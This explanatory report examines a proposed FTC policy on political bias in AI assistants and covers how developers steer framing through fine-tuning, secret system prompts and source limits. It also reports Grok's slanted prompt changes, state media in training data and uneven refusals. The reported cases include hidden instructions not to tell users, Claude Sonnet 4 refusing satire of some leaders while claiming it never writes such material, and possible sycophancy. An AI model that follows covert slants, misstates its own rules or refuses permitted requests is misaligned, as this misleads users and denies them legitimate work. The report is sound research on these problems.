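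xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case. The legislature replaced the law in May, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC maintains that it "poses many of the same concerns". In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital-rights groups, reply that the revised law covers systems that materially influence decisions about such things as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must supply documentation, companies using the systems must notify the people affected, and courts divide liability under discrimination law that already existed. The law excludes systems that their makers do not intend for such decisions, so it has almost no bearing on what a general chatbot tells a user about politics.

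The FTC makes two legal claims about Colorado. The three groups accept the first, that obeying a state law is no defence for deceiving consumers. The second is that federal law overrides a state law that forces a company to deceive. This may be true, but the groups could find no such state law. The FTC's own disclosure defence also weakens the claim, because a company that changed its outputs to satisfy Colorado could tell its users and comply with both governments. Arnold & Porter suggest a possible reply, that state pressure makes hidden changes more likely and that such changes are hard to disclose fully.

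The FTC also assumes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes this. If a hiring system has learned from old records to mark down graduates of women's colleges, removing that penalty may well improve its predictions. In other cases, forcing equal results on groups that differ in some relevant way would make predictions worse. The effect depends on the system, so a general policy statement can't settle the question.

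### Two steered assistants

Suppose two companies sell assistants called Lark and Raven, and both advertise "accurate, unbiased answers". Each company has written a secret system prompt about voter ID laws. Lark's prompt tells it to emphasise the citizens who lack ID and to leave out large studies that found little effect on turnout. Raven's prompt tells it to emphasise proven cases of election fraud and to leave out that voter impersonation, the kind of fraud an ID check can stop, is rare. Both assistants could follow these instructions without stating anything false.

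Both advertisements are representations, and each company has omitted to mention its prompt. A reasonable person who asked whether such laws are a good idea would probably take either answer for an honest summary of the evidence, and so would be misled. The advertising claim is explicit, so the FTC would presume it is material. Both companies have broken their promise to be "unbiased", unless the word is too vague for the FTC to enforce. A notice on the chat screen that Lark takes a progressive view, or that Raven takes a conservative one, should protect either company equally.

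Equal verdicts would not be enough, because the FTC also chooses whom to investigate. An official who sees Lark's emphasis as ideology and Raven's as common sense will never investigate Raven. An even-handed agency would need to ask both assistants the same questions in both political directions, and treat a wish for racial equity and an owner's dislike of immigration as the same kind of motive.

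Some of the FTC's wording would allow this. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* notes that the motives the FTC lists include a developer's own policy preferences, which could belong to either political side. But the FTC's specific examples of ideology, "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'", are both concerns of the left.

An example from the other side came in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A later version praised Elon Musk extravagantly. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF complain that the government took no action against xAI over such episodes. This suggests favouritism but doesn't prove it, since xAI blamed the South African answers on an unauthorised change to the system prompt and reversed it. Clearer evidence would be a lasting, deliberate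 slant to the right that the FTC knew about and ignored.

### Who decides what is accurate

CyberScoop counted more than 300 comments on the proposal. Critics from both left and right opposed it, including civil-liberties groups, the libertarian Cato Institute and the free-market R Street Institute. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt it in full, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to present progressive values as neutral truth.

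Most critics object that the FTC would become a judge of political truth. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) warns against a "Federal Truth Commission". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), writing for the technology think tank TechFreedom, found a close precedent in 2004, when the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The FTC's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw no way to evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news itself. The FTC had pursued encyclopedia publishers over their sales methods but never over their articles, although the publishers had promised impartiality for decades.

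Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that officials' own record on facts is a reason for caution. The White House has described the 2020 election as "rigged and stolen", and the Centers for Disease Control now rejects the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. An assistant that answered correctly on both subjects would contradict the government that judged it. The groups say they would object equally if a future FTC used the same power over answers on climate science.

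They also dispute the idea that a developer could return a model to an original truthful state by leaving it alone. A model is not much use for answering questions until its developer has fine-tuned it, so every assistant reflects someone's choices. That makes "unaltered" a poor standard of accuracy, though it does not excuse a company that lies about its choices.

### The limits of the FTC's powers

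Szóka and colleagues argue that most of the advertising claims the FTC quotes are puffery, boasts too vague to prove false. In 2020 a federal appeals court threw out a false-advertising claim by the conservative video producer PragerU, partly because YouTube's statements about giving everyone a voice were puffery. Calling a chatbot "truth-seeking" is probably puffery too. Calling it "accurate" is harder to dismiss because people rely on that claim, but accuracy is much easier to test on the date of an election than on the causes of crime.

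They also argue that Section 5 covers only commercial speech, and that the FTC was wrong to call a company's motives irrelevant. The two sides may be discussing different speech. A political answer in a chat window is usually not an advertisement, but the web page that sells the subscription is, whatever the company's reason for misdescribing the product. However, the FTC can't always judge the web page without judging the answer.

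The evidence on what consumers expect is thin. The FTC relies on a finding by Anthropic that about 9% of users check facts Claude gives them, and infers that more than 90% accept the answers without checking. People may skip a check because they are busy, and the figure doesn't measure whether they expect political neutrality. Szóka and colleagues add that a promise a company makes under government pressure, including to win a federal contract, is not good evidence of what matters to consumers. Otherwise, one agency could require a company to promise neutrality and another could sue it for breaking that promise.

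The power to override state law is even weaker. The ACLU was among the groups that opposed this part of the proposal (ACLU, 2026). Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare it to the Federal Communications Commission's 2005 policy statement on internet access. When the commission tried to enforce the statement's principles against the cable company Comcast, a federal appeals court overturned the order in 2010 because a policy statement cannot give an agency authority that Congress has not granted.

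### Vague terms and informal pressure

The FTC admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". Critics say this makes the statement useful for jawboning even if no court would uphold it, since a company could avoid the cost of an investigation by softening whichever answers officials seem to dislike. A company might also find the statement harder to challenge than the threats in NRA v. Vullo, because those were aimed at particular companies and the statement names none.

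The president's control over the FTC makes this more worrying. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Supreme Court has since ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may remove commissioners (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, 2026). Both remaining commissioners approved the draft.

In one of their examples, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF wrongly suggest that an FTC request for complaints about social media censorship helped push Meta to loosen its hate-speech rules. Meta changed those rules on 7 January 2025, and the FTC did not make its request until February. The groups' general point about the cost of an investigation does not depend on this example.

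### The FTC's best reply and a narrower rule

The FTC's best reply is that it would regulate sales claims, not the chatbot's answers. Under the draft, a company may make its assistant as partisan as it likes if it tells its customers. Courts have allowed something similar for books. In a 2020 case over a diabetes guide from Agora Financial, a federal judge refused to assess the book's medical theories but let the FTC challenge two statements in the advertising. One was that the method had nothing to do with changing your diet, although part of the book was entirely about diet.

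Secret instructions are also a real problem for users. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, points out that people now use assistants for legal, financial and medical questions. Szóka and colleagues trust users to compare assistants and switch, but a user who puts the same question to Lark and Raven learns only that they disagree, and can't tell whether either has a secret instruction.

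The reply succeeds for some claims and fails for others, depending on what the FTC would have to prove.

| What the company tells customers | What would prove it false | Must the FTC judge the politics? |
|---|---|---|
| "We never instruct the assistant to favour a party" | The system prompt or the training instructions | Very little |
| "It scored 95% on this published test of political bias" | The test results | No, though the test itself may be poor |
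| "It gives accurate answers" | Errors on questions with settled answers | Often, once the question is disputed |
| "Fair and balanced" | An agreed standard of balance | Yes |

The FTC's AI cases are mostly about claims it can check, such as DoNotPay's advertising that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. Free Press (2026), a media-reform group, cites such cases as the proper use of Section 5. Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC policy director now at TechFreedom, agrees that consumers deserve to know when a company has designed a system to pursue undisclosed objectives. He wants the FTC to apply its 1983 test unchanged and to all viewpoints alike, with evidence that the company actually made the claim and that consumers actually had the expectations at issue.

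A court might also strike down the draft's disclosure rule. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to require product disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". A notice that an assistant puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither, because the developer may sincerely believe that its choices make the answers better.

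Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a duty to publish system prompts has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge, because the text already exists and the company would not have to characterise its own values. They also cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about prompts. A duty to list the sources of training data might survive for similar reasons. They would wait before requiring scores on bias tests, because researchers have not yet agreed on tests that reliably measure bias.

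Such a rule would expose Lark and Raven at once. It would miss a company that put the same preference into its model through fine-tuning, which leaves no text for users to read. To cover that case, the rule would also have to include the written instructions a company gives the people who rate its model's answers. Companies would resist this more strongly because those instructions are valuable to competitors.

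## How a developer sets an assistant's political framing

Secret system prompts gave Lark and Raven their political slant. Their makers could have used other methods, which differ in cost, precision and the evidence they leave.

| Means | What it changes | Speed and cost | Precision | What an outsider could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model's knowledge and associations | Months, and often many millions of dollars | Low | Very little, unless the developer lists its sources |
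| Fine-tuning | Opinions, tone and habits | Hours to weeks; a few hundred dollars for a simple version | Moderate, since changes can spread to other topics | Different answers, but no text to read |
| Behaviour rules | What the developer trains the model to do | Quick to write, slow to train in | Depends on the training | The rules, if the company publishes them |
| System prompt | Instructions in every conversation | Minutes, almost free | Good for single answers, with unpredictable side effects | A published or leaked prompt, or a sudden change in answers |
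| Retrieval sources | Citations and recent facts | Minutes, cheap | High for citations, low for conclusions | The citations |
| Topic filter | Whether the assistant answers | Minutes, cheap | High for a narrow topic | Refusals |

The best-documented cases involve Grok, Truth Social's Truth Search and Gab AI. In all three, the owners made their own choices, and no evidence of a government order has emerged. The cases are still relevant to government pressure because a company that gave in to it would use the same tools.

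### Training text and fine-tuning

Changing the training text is the slowest method, and its results are hard to predict. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued the training of two existing models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models generally moved towards the politics of the new text, but most of the shifts were small.

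Fine-tuning needs far less text. For The New York Times' *See How Easily A.I. Chatbots Can Be Taught to Spew Disinformation* (2024), reporters fine-tuned copies of a free model from the French company Mistral on posts from Parler, a right-wing social network. The researcher David Rozado tested the method more systematically in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). He fine-tuned one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on left-leaning magazines and books and another on right-leaning ones, using roughly 30,000 short texts for each. Both versions then scored on the intended side in political tests. He had spent less than $300 on an earlier right-wing model.

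Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can also change its answers on others. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Kai Chen and colleagues prepared about 6,000 questions on six political topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. When they fine-tuned models on slanted answers about one topic, the models' answers also shifted on other topics, even unrelated ones. A developer who wanted to change only the answers on immigration might therefore change those on guns or science too, which would give outsiders more places to notice the change. The models in these experiments are now old, and a large company with more data and better tests could probably limit this spread.

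A small company can deliberately build a partisan chatbot. Gab, a far-right social network, launched a set of chatbots in early 2024. Gilbert reports in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that the default chatbot, Arya, revealed instructions to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and to oppose vaccines. Arya also told WIRED that Trump had won the 2020 election and that climate change was not real.

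Arya scored furthest to the right of the seven chatbots Brookings tested in 2025. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others rated the parties equally or declined to rate them. Arya also changed its answer between attempts on 42.5% of the questions and garbled some of the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". These faults may reflect Gab's limited resources more than its politics.

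Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to fine-tuning, but the instructions Gilbert describes must have contributed to the earlier version's answers. Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, points out that Gab gives too little technical information for anyone to know how its aims affect the model. But Gab is open about its aims. Its chief executive, Andrew Torba, has boasted that Arya is the only model that consistently tests in the "right-wing quadrant".

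Larger developers usually write down how they want a model to behave, then have human raters or another model grade its answers against that description during fine-tuning. Adding an instruction such as "present the strongest arguments on each side" has little effect until the developer trains the model to follow it. The developer must also decide which questions have two sides. A rule requiring balance would produce different answers about the 2020 election depending on whether raters treated the result as a fact or a controversy.

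### Grok's system prompt

Grok replies to posts on X in public, so users quickly notice when its answers change. xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, had several problems with Grok's system prompt in 2025. In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change.

Someone at xAI made the change behind Grok's "white genocide" replies in the early hours of 14 May. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to enforce reviews, monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The change came to light quickly because Grok repeated the claims even to people who hadn't asked about South Africa. If it had repeated them only to people who had, the altered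 prompt might have lasted much longer.

The July changes were official policy. In June, Grok had said that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On the evening of 6 July, xAI added lines to the prompt that *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* quotes. They instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, with "no need to repeat this to the user", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The prompt already included a warning in May against automatically deferring to mainstream media, as Fortune (2025) notes, so xAI was strengthening an existing instruction.

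Two days later Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code outside the model. It said the code had run for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. The company withdrew Grok's permission to be politically incorrect, then restored it on 15 July.

Musk also changed at least one of Grok's answers overnight, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning, and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his.

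The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes how the newspaper measured the wider effect by running Grok with old prompts. Reporters connected to Grok through xAI's interface for software developers, supplied the prompts xAI had used on different dates, and asked 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok said with the May prompt that it could not answer without neutral statistics, but named the left with the July prompt.

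By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article quoted by FlowingData (2025). Musk had been complaining that Grok was too "woke", so xAI's instructions were effective but imprecise.

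The Times also tested a business version of Grok that lacks these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. Those posts evidently did not give Grok a strong conservative slant, and most of the public version's slant seems to have come from the prompt. Brookings attributed Grok's rightward move to fine-tuning, but the Times reproduced such a move by changing prompts, and xAI may have used both methods.

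Almost a year later, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) found that Grok still cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. Schaul's test for The Washington Post used the models behind the assistants, so it may have missed the effect of the prompt Grok uses on X.

Musk was a White House adviser until the end of May 2025, so in the earlier episodes his role as owner is hard to separate from his role in government. By July he had fallen out publicly with Trump, and the changes followed his own complaints. Grok shows that a company could carry out an official's request within hours. The company would have much less control over what else changed, and a public embarrassment like the one on 8 July could reveal what it had done.

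### Truth Search's sources

Truth Social's parent company, Trump Media, launched a test version of Truth Search in August 2025. It runs on technology from Perplexity, a company whose assistant answers questions by searching the web. Axios reporters put seven questions to Truth Search and to Perplexity's public site at about the same time, including what happened at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and whether Trump lost the 2020 election (*Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources*, 2025).

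Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Search's answers. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Perplexity's own site cited a wider range, including Wikipedia, NPR and Politico, and none of its sources appeared in Truth Search's answers. In a similar comparison, Android Authority found as many as 20 sources in a Perplexity answer but far fewer in Truth Search's.

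Perplexity told Axios that its customers can restrict the sources their search tools use, and that Truth Social would be responsible for any such limit. Truth Social had not mentioned a limit in its announcement, and Trump Media did not respond to questions. Trump is Trump Media's main owner, through a trust, but the company's choice of sources for its search tool is a business decision, not an act of government.

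Most of the answers were similar despite the different sources. The model had already learned who won the 2020 election, for example, and Fox News had reported it too. Sometimes the sources hardly mattered because they were off topic. When Brookings asked about public funding for broadcasters, Truth Search cited one article on public broadcasting alongside others on matters such as Trump's visit to the United Nations. A restricted list of sources would probably have more influence on questions about last week's news, because the model has no earlier knowledge of it.

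A government can also choose a chatbot's sources without fully controlling its answers. On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot about federal services that uses Gemini and Grok. Legum (2026) explains in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that it bases its answers on official government sources. On its first day it said that Joe Biden had won in 2020 and that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. The government had picked the sources, but they included records that contradicted the president.

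### Refusals on America.gov

The next morning, America.gov refused to answer some of the same questions. Asked again about fraud in the 2020 election, it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still corrected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, so if someone had added a filter or an instruction, it was narrow.

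The refusals were also inconsistent. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that the chatbot refused to answer her at about 9:15 a.m., while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, it was answering her again. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered her several innocent explanations. The election question may be so close to what the model treats as "too political" that chance decides the reply. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and the site reuses some answers for up to two hours.

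Stored answers would also fit a deliberate change, because some users would keep getting the old replies for a while. Several news organisations received straightforward answers on the first day, and the refusals on the second day used similar wording, so a change of settings seems more likely than chance. But the White House said only that it would keep updating the site, and nobody outside has seen the instructions. Even if officials made the change, they were adjusting the government's own product, not pressing Google or xAI to alter theirs.

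### Watching for changes that nobody announces

Outsiders noticed the change at America.gov because reporters happened to ask the same question on two consecutive days. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system to make such checks regularly. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of subjects for opinion research, plus 20 that are heavily censored in China. Every two weeks, their software sent each page to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the Chinese model DeepSeek, with the instruction "repeat after me". It counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat". They used the same version of each page every time, so edits to Wikipedia could not affect the refusal rate.

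Refusals were rare overall, at 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China. The system also detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced.

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Dai and colleagues suggest that this could be a response to outside pressure over the war in Gaza. But each topic has only about ten pages, so the increase is roughly four pages. GPT-4.1 also gave the length of the text as the reason for about 70% of all its refusals, though it sometimes repeated longer pages. GPT-5 showed no such increase, although it was by then the main model in ChatGPT and the obvious one to change first if OpenAI had wanted to satisfy critics.

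The evidence for the other change is stronger. In early September GPT-5 began refusing two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which raised its refusal rate on abortion from zero to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% about a week later. To rule out chance, Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Page | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
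| Abortion | 88, with indirect refusals in the other 12 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (an unrelated page, for comparison) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 was clearly refusing pages on abortion at that point. The repeated tests are weaker evidence that this was new, because the earlier rounds had sent each page only once. For instance, GPT-4.1 had not previously refused the page on anti-abortion movements, but a model that refuses a page three times in four would still repeat it one time in four. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals probably increased.

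It is unclear why GPT-5 began refusing. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills on 3 September, a day after the date recorded for GPT-5's first refusals. OpenAI may have been reacting to the debate, but GPT-5 objected to "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which would also fit a general rule about medical safety. The change could also have been a side effect of an update made for another purpose.

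This kind of monitoring also misses much of a model's framing, because a model could repeat a Wikipedia page perfectly and still give a slanted answer to a question about the same subject. Some replies in the study avoided the task without refusing. DeepSeek replaced a passage on Taiwan with a statement that the island is an "inalienable part of China", and GPT-5 sometimes offered a "neutral" summary instead of the text. Dai and colleagues left such replies out of their refusal rates because finding them took too much manual work.

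Cost is another obstacle. Weekly checks of the three models would cost an estimated $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Repeating every query enough times to rule out chance could multiply that by a hundred, to more than $1 million.

### What companies disclose

Companies could make this work much easier by publishing their rules and prompts. In May 2025, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies that had made their system prompts public. The five largest American developers have all made some public commitment on politics.

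| Company | Behaviour rules | System prompts | Stated position on politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Detailed Model Spec | Does not routinely publish ChatGPT's | Objective point of view by default |
| Anthropic | Long "constitution" (January 2026) | Publishes those for its Claude apps | Balanced information, neutral terms and generally no unrequested opinions on divisive issues |
| Google | Short guidelines for the Gemini app | Does not routinely publish them | A range of views on contested subjects |
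| Meta | No comparably detailed rulebook with Llama 4 (April 2025) | Does not routinely publish its assistant's | Aims to remove bias and explain both sides of a dispute |
| xAI | Mostly in its prompts | Publishes Grok's on GitHub | "Truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on subjective political questions (July 2025) |

The wording of xAI's position comes from *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an outsider's copy of Grok's prompt. The prompt also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI would generally let a user request a one-sided essay. Companies that promise neutrality can therefore mean different things by it.

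Outsiders also extract prompts that companies do not publish. The collection *System Prompts Leaks* includes versions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Extracted prompts are less reliable than published ones, because a model may invent or omit lines when it reproduces its instructions.

xAI's openness had a real benefit. With dated prompts, outsiders could connect a new sentence in Grok's instructions to a change in its answers. But the published record was incomplete. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that xAI's explanation of the antisemitic posts quoted an instruction telling Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That line was missing from the prompts xAI had published. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use, instead of relying on staff to post it.

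Even a complete record of prompts would not reveal what a model learned in training. In July 2025, users who tested Grok 4 and read its visible reasoning found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a political question. In one case, the reasoning included the line "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration." The Decoder reports that nothing in the official prompt told it to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

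## How state media and speech laws shape models without an order

A government that fills the web with its own text and suppresses criticism can influence an assistant without contacting the company that makes it. Developers train their models on the text that remains online, and the models learn from it how people write about that country's leaders.

State media have an advantage in training data because they are usually free to read. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many good independent publishers are making their text harder to collect, while governments have long given theirs away. The problem should be worst in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state-media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web text in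 Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China. States also publish in foreign languages. Russia's English-language state media cover world affairs broadly, while Ukraine's mostly cover Ukraine.

Censorship distorts training text in a less visible way. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, cites Russia's restrictions on "LGBT propaganda", which since 2023 have in effect criminalized public disagreement with the state about LGBT rights. A developer who collected every Russian web page on the subject would still get a one-sided picture, because the law punishes people who express the other view. TildeOpen's developers therefore filtered Russian-language text on such topics. This reduces the Russian state's influence on the model, but it also lets the developers decide which Russian opinions the model learns from.

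### Chinese state media in training data

The study by Waight and colleagues has six parts, five of them about China. They began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. One held 530,694 articles, printed in commercial as well as party newspapers, that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

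The researchers then looked for long runs of the same words in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use. More than 3.1 million of its roughly 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

Matches were more common in documents about politics. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned a particular political leader or institution matched, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Blocking official websites would remove little of this material, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

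OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested the models for traces of state media. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state texts, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it supplied the rest. If a model can finish such a phrase word for word, the phrase was probably in its training data. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

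These tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the study's co-authors, later found that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates. Newer models may memorise more text of every kind, so this increase doesn't necessarily mean that developers now use more state media.

### What happened when researchers added state media

Finding state media in the training data does not show that it changes answers. The ideal test would be to train a large commercial model twice, once with the state media and once without, but this would cost far too much. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13b instead, a small model from Meta that had seen relatively little Chinese. They continued its original training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

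- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and dates
- a random sample of Chinese web text without either kind of article

They then gave each version ordinary fine-tuning in English, asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese, and compared each answer with the original model's. After extra training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra training had made no difference. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

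The answers to one question show how large the change could be.

| Version of the model | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| Original | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| With 64,000 general web documents | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| With 64,000 other state-controlled articles | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| With 64,000 scripted articles | No, it is a democratic country |

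Comparing the three sets helps rule out the simpler explanation that Chinese text is friendlier to China only because Chinese people wrote it. If that were true, general web text should have made models as friendly to China as scripted news did. The comparison may even understate the state's influence, because the general web text was also subject to censorship.

The extra training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese and less in Korean, in line with how much of their writing overlaps with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed somewhat.

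The experiment trained Llama on thousands of state articles in a row, a much higher concentration than a commercial model would get. OpenAI or Anthropic would mix such articles with an enormous amount of other text and then fine-tune the model heavily. The experiment therefore shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted those of ChatGPT or Claude.

### The same question in two languages

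A model answering in Chinese relies more on the Chinese text in its training data, so any effect of Chinese state media should be stronger in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants then compared the unlabelled answers and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time, but about half the time when the questions had nothing to do with China.

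The researchers extended the test to more models, using an AI model to judge the answers. Each company's larger model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese more often, in 88.2% of cases for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and in 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5. The pattern also held for questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. For several models, asking in Chinese also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but made no clear difference for Britain or the United States.

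To see whether this happens outside China, the researchers chose 37 other countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its language. They asked about 134 questions on each country, in English and in the local language. Countries with less press freedom tended to get more favourable answers in their own language than in English. Countries with the freest press got roughly equally favourable answers in both languages, or more critical ones in their own. The pattern remained when the researchers compared local-language answers with Chinese or Spanish ones instead of English.

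The 37-country result is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the rest in many other ways, including how much text exists in their languages. The judging is also a weakness, because GPT-4o judged the answers of OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged those of Anthropic's, so a judge could share the bias it was supposed to detect.

Sycophancy could also produce a gap between a model's answers in different languages. A question in Chinese suggests that the user is from China, and a model might give an answer likely to please such a user. The Llama experiment makes the state-media explanation more plausible but does not rule out sycophancy in commercial models. Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six parts of their study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six. That seems right, though the size of the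 effect in commercial models is still unknown.

Official text can also influence models in harmless or useful ways. In a smaller test on vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public-health bodies influence answers through the same route.

Nothing in the study suggests a deal between companies and governments. Margaret Roberts, a co-author, stresses in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that the findings do not show companies trying to please these governments, or governments controlling their media to influence chatbots. Governments may start to consider chatbots now that they know free, repetitive text can reach foreign readers through an American product. A company could close the gap between languages by secretly translating every question into English, but this would leave the state's text in the model and make its influence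 harder to detect.

### Requests to criticise leaders

Laws against criticising rulers may also affect answers given outside the countries that passed them. In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about political leaders and institutions. Half the targets were in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The others were in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or do not enforce them.

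On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. The Board used a statistical model to estimate that the odds of a refusal were nearly nine times higher for the restrictive group. That estimate is rough because each group had only five hand-picked places, and anything from about 3 to 27 times is plausible.

The Board sent its requests in English from Australia to models hosted mainly in the United States, and switched off the hosting companies' optional safety filters. Thai or Saudi law therefore gave no obvious reason to refuse them. The models differed widely, as the figures for eight of them show.

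| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

Asked five times for a flyer criticising each leader, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every one about Trump and King Charles III but none about the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It sometimes claimed that it never wrote such material about any political leader.

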